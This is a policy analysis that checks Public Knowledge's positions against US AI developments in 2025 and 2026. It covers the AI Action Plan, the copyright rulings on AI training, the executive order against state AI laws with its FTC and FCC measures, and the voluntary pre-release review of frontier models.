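Public Knowledge put it too mildly when it said that the plan "ignores" environmental risks. The White House explicitly rejected "radical climate dogma", wanted NIST to delete climate change from its risk framework, and proposed faster permits and fewer requirements under the clean air and water laws. The text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) does not mention wind or solar power. It does call for geothermal and nuclear energy, two of the four sources Public Knowledge had asked for, so describing the plan as an attack on green energy is only partly accurate.

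#### What the group praised

Most of the praise was accurate. The White House wanted NIST to publish guidelines agencies could use to evaluate AI systems, and proposed places to test them under realistic conditions. It asked the Defense Department's research agency to lead a program on interpretability, the study of why a model produces a particular output. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would work with developers to test advanced models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons.

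The AI Action Plan praised open models for reasons close to Garcia's: startups can build on them without depending on one supplier, and researchers need access to their weights. But it left out the purchasing preference that Public Knowledge had hoped for, and proposed only that NTIA bring people together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to use open models. Public Knowledge praised this part of the plan without mentioning the missing preference.

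### The dispute over copyright

Garcia correctly noted that the plan does not address copyright. Trump raised the subject in his speech, arguing that paying for every book or article an AI system learns from is "not doable" (Institute for Policy Innovation, *President Trump's Comments on Copyright & AI (excerpt)*, 2025). He qualified this by saying that "you can't copy or plagiarize an article" (Clifford, *Trump Says AI Should Be Able to Use Some Copyrighted Material*, 2025).

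Garcia said Trump was "absolutely correct" about protecting everyone's rights to read and learn. This was a generous reading, since Trump had argued mainly that contract negotiations would be impractical for the AI industry, while Public Knowledge was defending every reader's right. According to Publishers Weekly's *Trump's AI Action Plan Would Nuke Copyright Law* (2025), officials later said the administration wanted the courts to settle the question.

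Publishers had asked for the opposite policy. The Association of American Publishers, in its comments on the plan, urged the government to encourage licensing and to reject "bloated fair use arguments" that would enrich technology companies at the expense of authors and publishers. The Copyright Alliance's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) credited existing copyright law with making the United States a global leader. The two sides disagreed about what existing law allows, but neither asked for AI to be exempt from it.

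#### The group's reply

Public Knowledge had already answered the licensing argument in *Courts Agree*, a post about two June 2025 rulings by federal trial judges in California. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called training on books "spectacularly transformative", meaning it gave them a very different purpose. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer. No test in that case got Meta's model to reproduce more than 50 tokens, or pieces of words, from any of the plaintiffs' books.

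Both judges refused to count lost licensing fees as a harm, and Public Knowledge agreed that counting them would be circular. A copyright owner could in theory charge for any use, so if the missing fee counted as harm, it would weigh against fair use in every case. This reasoning is persuasive where the market is only theoretical, but less so if developers already pay for similar data, because the owner can then point to actual sales that free copying might replace.

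The judges disagreed about "market dilution", the idea that large numbers of AI-generated books could reduce demand for books written by people. Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well, but a model can produce books far faster than schoolchildren can. Chhabria took the theory seriously, although the plaintiffs in his case had not argued it. Public Knowledge called it "fringe and unsubstantiated", which understates its support, since the group's own post acknowledged that the Copyright Office had tentatively endorsed it.

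The post's full title said that courts agreed AI training was fair use, but its text warned that fair use rulings depend heavily on their facts. Meta's victory in *Kadrey* was especially narrow. The law firm Taft explained in *Two Federal Judges Rule In Separate Cases* that the ruling covered only 13 plaintiffs, who had "made the wrong arguments", and that other authors could still sue Meta.

Neither judge excused piracy, and Alsup held that Anthropic's downloading of pirated books for its library was not fair use, even though the training was. Mills (2026) reported in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the case ended in a $1.5 billion settlement, approved in July 2026. Public Knowledge sensibly concluded that smaller developers need lawful public datasets, because few can spend millions of dollars buying and scanning printed books, as Anthropic later did.

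#### The first appeals ruling

Ross Intelligence appealed the February 2025 ruling against it. The company had trained its search tool on headnotes, short summaries of legal points that editors write for Thomson Reuters' database, Westlaw. The Library Copyright Alliance's *Thomson Reuters and West v. Ross Amicus Brief* (2025) lists Public Knowledge among the groups that supported Ross in September 2025. MediaPost's *Tech Groups Side Against Thomson Reuters In AI Copyright Battle* reported the groups' argument that banning the use of "paraphrased judicial holdings" to build a new research tool defeats copyright's purpose of encouraging useful works.

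Ross lost again on 29 September 2026, in the first decision by a US appeals court on copyright and AI training. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the Third Circuit found 2,243 headnotes original enough for copyright protection. The court held that Ross had not made fair use of them, because the company had trained its system to compete with Westlaw.

Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, treats the decision as a warning to companies like OpenAI and Meta. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that the judges stressed this was not a generative AI case. It also reported that lawyers expected to test the ruling's reach in pending lawsuits. The ruling does not bind the California courts. A chatbot trained on novels is also a less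 direct substitute for its training data than a legal search tool trained on a rival's summaries.

Even so, Garcia's March 2025 heading was wrong as a general statement, because at least one company has infringed copyright by training an AI system. The group's more cautious July 2023 position fits the rulings much better.

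## The order against state AI laws and what followed, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. According to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), Senator Marsha Blackburn had reportedly agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz the day before, but by that evening she was leading the effort to remove the moratorium.

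Public Knowledge had opposed the moratorium, but three weeks after the vote it said a federal standard could preempt state AI laws if it was "real, enforceable, and smarter than what states are already doing". The group admitted that a patchwork of state rules might eventually become a burden, but it did not want Congress to stop states from regulating AI and then fail to regulate it.

This fits Garcia's cautious view in 2023 that a single expert regulator would be the simplest way to get uniform rules. The condition is hard to apply, though, because a federal standard could be better than most states' laws but weaker than California's.

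### The leaked draft

In November 2025 Trump called for "one Federal Standard" to replace the patchwork of state AI laws (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). A draft executive order that leaked on 19 November included four tools for use against those laws: lawsuits, conditions on federal broadband money, a new reading of the law on deceptive business practices, and a national disclosure standard.

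Public Knowledge called the draft "illegal and illogical" the next day. Nat Purser, a senior policy advocate at the group, said the White House had "invented authorities and delegated non-existent powers". Purser agreed with Trump that the country should have one federal standard, but said that "only Congress can actually enact one".

The statement described the first two tools fairly but got the last one wrong. It said the draft told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and Trump's AI adviser to prepare rules for a uniform national framework. The FCC only had to consider a standard for reporting and disclosure. The adviser had to help write a proposal for Congress, so Purser's complaint that the White House was avoiding Congress was only partly fair.

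The White House then seemed to pause the draft while Congress again failed to pass a moratorium, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Trump signed the order on 11 December with all four tools from the draft.

### The signed order and its exceptions

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register, opens with Trump's case against state regulation. He argued that 50 different regimes make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, that some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws regulate business beyond the state's borders.

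The point about start-ups is reasonable, and Garcia made a similar one about paperwork in 2024. Purser (2026), in *Preemption Isn’t Governance. We Need a Federal Framework for AI*, also accepted that differing state laws create compliance problems, but did not think this justified stopping states from regulating.

The draft contained a better argument, which Trump left out of the final version. Companies that build one product for the whole country may design it for the strictest state, which would then set national policy without the consent of voters elsewhere. This is a good reason for Congress to write a national law, but it doesn't give the president the power to write one alone.

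Trump also added exceptions that were not in the draft. His advisers could not propose that Congress preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. The exceptions apply only to that proposal. The Justice Department could still sue over a state's child safety law, and the Commerce Department could still count the law against the state when distributing broadband money.

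#### Lawsuits against states

The draft gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. Trump kept the task force but narrowed its targets only slightly, to laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

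Public Knowledge said that the task force would "threaten, harass, and sue" states, though a judge would decide any lawsuit. The group's legal objection is in an earlier post by Harold Feld, *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* Feld explained that the Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, but that Congress has to pass a law to displace state rules. Even without such a law, states may not discriminate against outside businesses, for example by letting only local wineries ship to consumers. A state law that merely affects business elsewhere usually survives. For example, the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, which covers pigs raised in other states.

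Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI reached a similar conclusion about the state laws named in the draft. Bullock (2025) explained in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* that supporters of preemption rely on an older test, which lets courts strike down a law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Andreessen Horowitz argued that state AI safety laws fail this test because they are unlikely to make anyone much safer. Bullock answered that legislatures should make that judgment, and doubted that a federal court would overrule them.

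The Justice Department used a different legal theory when it first went to court. In April 2026 it joined a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reports that the department argued the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because companies could prevent unequal outcomes only by taking race, sex and religion into account.

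No court had ruled on this when Colorado replaced the law on 14 May, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The new version relies mainly on telling people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them. EPIC complained that it drops many safety and testing requirements.

The administration got much of what it wanted, but the lawsuit was probably only part of the reason. Colorado had already delayed its 2024 law after technology companies objected, and Bullock notes that the state's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, disliked the law enough to support federal preemption.

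#### Conditions on broadband money

Congress created the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program in 2021 to expand internet access. About $21 billion of that was for uses such as workforce training and digital literacy rather than building networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Democrat, Public Interest Groups Challenge Legality of White House AI Directive* (2025).

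Under the draft, the Commerce Department would list the state AI laws that conflict with Trump's policy and make states with those laws ineligible for the leftover broadband money, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies would consider similar conditions on their own grants, and a state could keep its grant by agreeing not to enforce its AI law. Trump kept both parts in the final order, adding only that the broadband condition applies to "onerous" laws. The order put much more pressure on states than the AI Action Plan, which covered only AI-related funding.

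Public Knowledge saw the conditions as an attempt to bully states. Purser later argued that any effort to repurpose money Congress had already allocated would face a challenge. According to Lawfare, the administration's implicit theory is that the broadband statute lets officials judge whether a state's spending plan is in the public interest, and that a state's AI laws can affect that judgment.

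That is hard to justify for a program about internet access. A federal court in Rhode Island had recently rejected a similar tactic, ruling that the Transportation Department could not require states to help enforce immigration law in return for grants. Bullock thought states had plausible arguments against the broadband conditions too, but would not predict the outcome.

Bullock also thought the threat to funding was the part of the draft most likely to affect state laws. A state might wait years for its money even if it won in court. California can afford to wait, but a small rural state may decide that an AI law is not worth the risk. Purser is correct that the president cannot overrule states "by decree", but the threat to funding could still deter them from passing AI laws.

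#### The Federal Trade Commission's reading of deception

The draft directed the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that make AI models alter their "truthful outputs". Trump signed this part unchanged. The order gave the chairman 90 days, but the FTC did not release a proposed policy statement until 1 July 2026.

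According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), the FTC reasoned that AI companies market their products as giving the best answer they can, so a company that steers a model away from a correct answer without telling users may be deceiving them. The FTC added that a state law requiring such deception would conflict with federal law and therefore be invalid.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw its policy statement, in Public Knowledge's most detailed response to any part of the order. They argued that a policy statement has no legal force and cannot preempt anything. Their best precedent was a case that began with a complaint from Public Knowledge and Free Press. In 2008 the FCC acted on the complaint and tried to enforce an internet policy statement against Comcast, but an appeals court threw out the FCC's order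 because policy statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority".

The three groups also argued that the FTC had not identified any state law that requires deception, and pointed out that Colorado's new law requires companies to give people more information. This argument is convincing for the new law but less so for the 2024 version, which banned algorithmic discrimination and might have led a developer to change a model's answers. Even then, the FTC's proposal would let a company avoid liability by clearly disclosing what it had done, so it could adjust its model to satisfy a state, tell its customers, and obey both laws.

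The groups' other main argument was about free speech. They started from Public Knowledge's 2025 point that no AI system is free of values, and compared a developer's design choices to a newspaper's editorial decisions, which the government may not punish for being inaccurate or ideological. They were more open to factual disclosure, such as requiring companies to publish their system prompts, the standing instructions they give their models.

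If a developer's choices about output are protected speech, a company could use the same free speech argument against the enforceable rules on bias that Public Knowledge itself wanted in 2023. The comments address this partly by defending state laws on how lenders and employers use AI, since those laws govern decisions rather than speech. But a rule against bias in a general chatbot's answers would be much harder to defend on that basis.

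#### A disclosure standard from the FCC

The draft gave the FCC 90 days from the Commerce Department's list to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would preempt conflicting state laws. Bullock thought the likely targets were California's and New York's transparency laws for the most advanced models. The FCC provision, too, was the same in the signed order.

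Feld had already argued that the FCC could not do this, because an agency can preempt state law only in areas that Congress has authorized it to regulate. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, had cited its power over state laws that block "modern infrastructure", but Feld pointed out that the statute refers to telecommunications services. AI is not a telecommunications service, and a federal appeals court has held that broadband isn't either. The FCC had also given up most of its authority over broadband during Trump's first term, which left it with even less authority that it could extend to AI.

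This is the group's strongest objection to the order, and some supporters of preemption share it. Bullock quoted one of them, Lawrence Spiwak, who called the attempt to use communications law against state AI rules "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Bullock also suggested a more modest reading, in which the FCC would only recommend a standard for Congress to pass.

In a separate inquiry into obstacles to building networks, the FCC had asked whether it should eventually consider preempting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026) reported in January that the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, opposed the idea.

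### The March 2026 framework and Congress

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the legislative proposal that Trump had ordered. In it, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). Mondaq reports that states would keep their general consumer and child protection laws and their control over zoning and their own use of AI.

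Two parts of the framework directly conflict with Public Knowledge's agenda. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the framework would shield developers from lawsuits and says Congress should not create a new federal rulemaking agency. The framework is closer to the group's view on copyright, since it opposes mandatory licenses for training data and leaves infringement to the courts.

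In its joint filing to the FTC, Public Knowledge commented briefly on the framework. It supported the White House's idea that Americans should be able to seek redress when federal agencies censor AI platforms, and pointed out that the FTC was proposing to dictate what those platforms say. In a 2026 article, Purser argued more generally that Congress should preempt state law one issue at a time, and only where it adopts strong federal protections on the same issue.

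The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, comes closer to meeting that test. It would stop states from adding new obligations for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November 2026 Trahan proposed making the federal rules a floor, so that states could keep stronger laws. This would remove the difficulty of meeting Public Knowledge's 2025 condition, because Congress would no longer need to pass stronger rules than the strictest state. It would also give up much of the uniformity that Trump wants, since companies would still have to follow different rules in different states.

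### Voluntary review of frontier models

Trump's next major AI order, on 2 June 2026, dealt with the most capable models. He had planned to sign a similar version on 21 May but decided against it because he worried it would hurt American competitiveness. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the order calls for a voluntary system in which developers submit certain models to federal agencies for review 30 days before release. Officials had until 1 August to design the system, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026).

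The National Security Agency runs the classified benchmarks used in the review. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the review the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. Biden had required developers to report their own test results, while Trump made participation voluntary but gave the government a chance to examine the models itself.

Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), warned that officials might use the review to extract concessions from developers. Because the thresholds are classified, officials could also widen or narrow the review's scope without telling the public. The concern is reasonable, since the government has other ways to press companies. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that in the same month the government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public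 access to a model. A developer that has seen this may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

Public Knowledge does not appear to have published a response to the June order. The group's 2024 proposal also made testing before release optional, but it offered lenient liability for passing.
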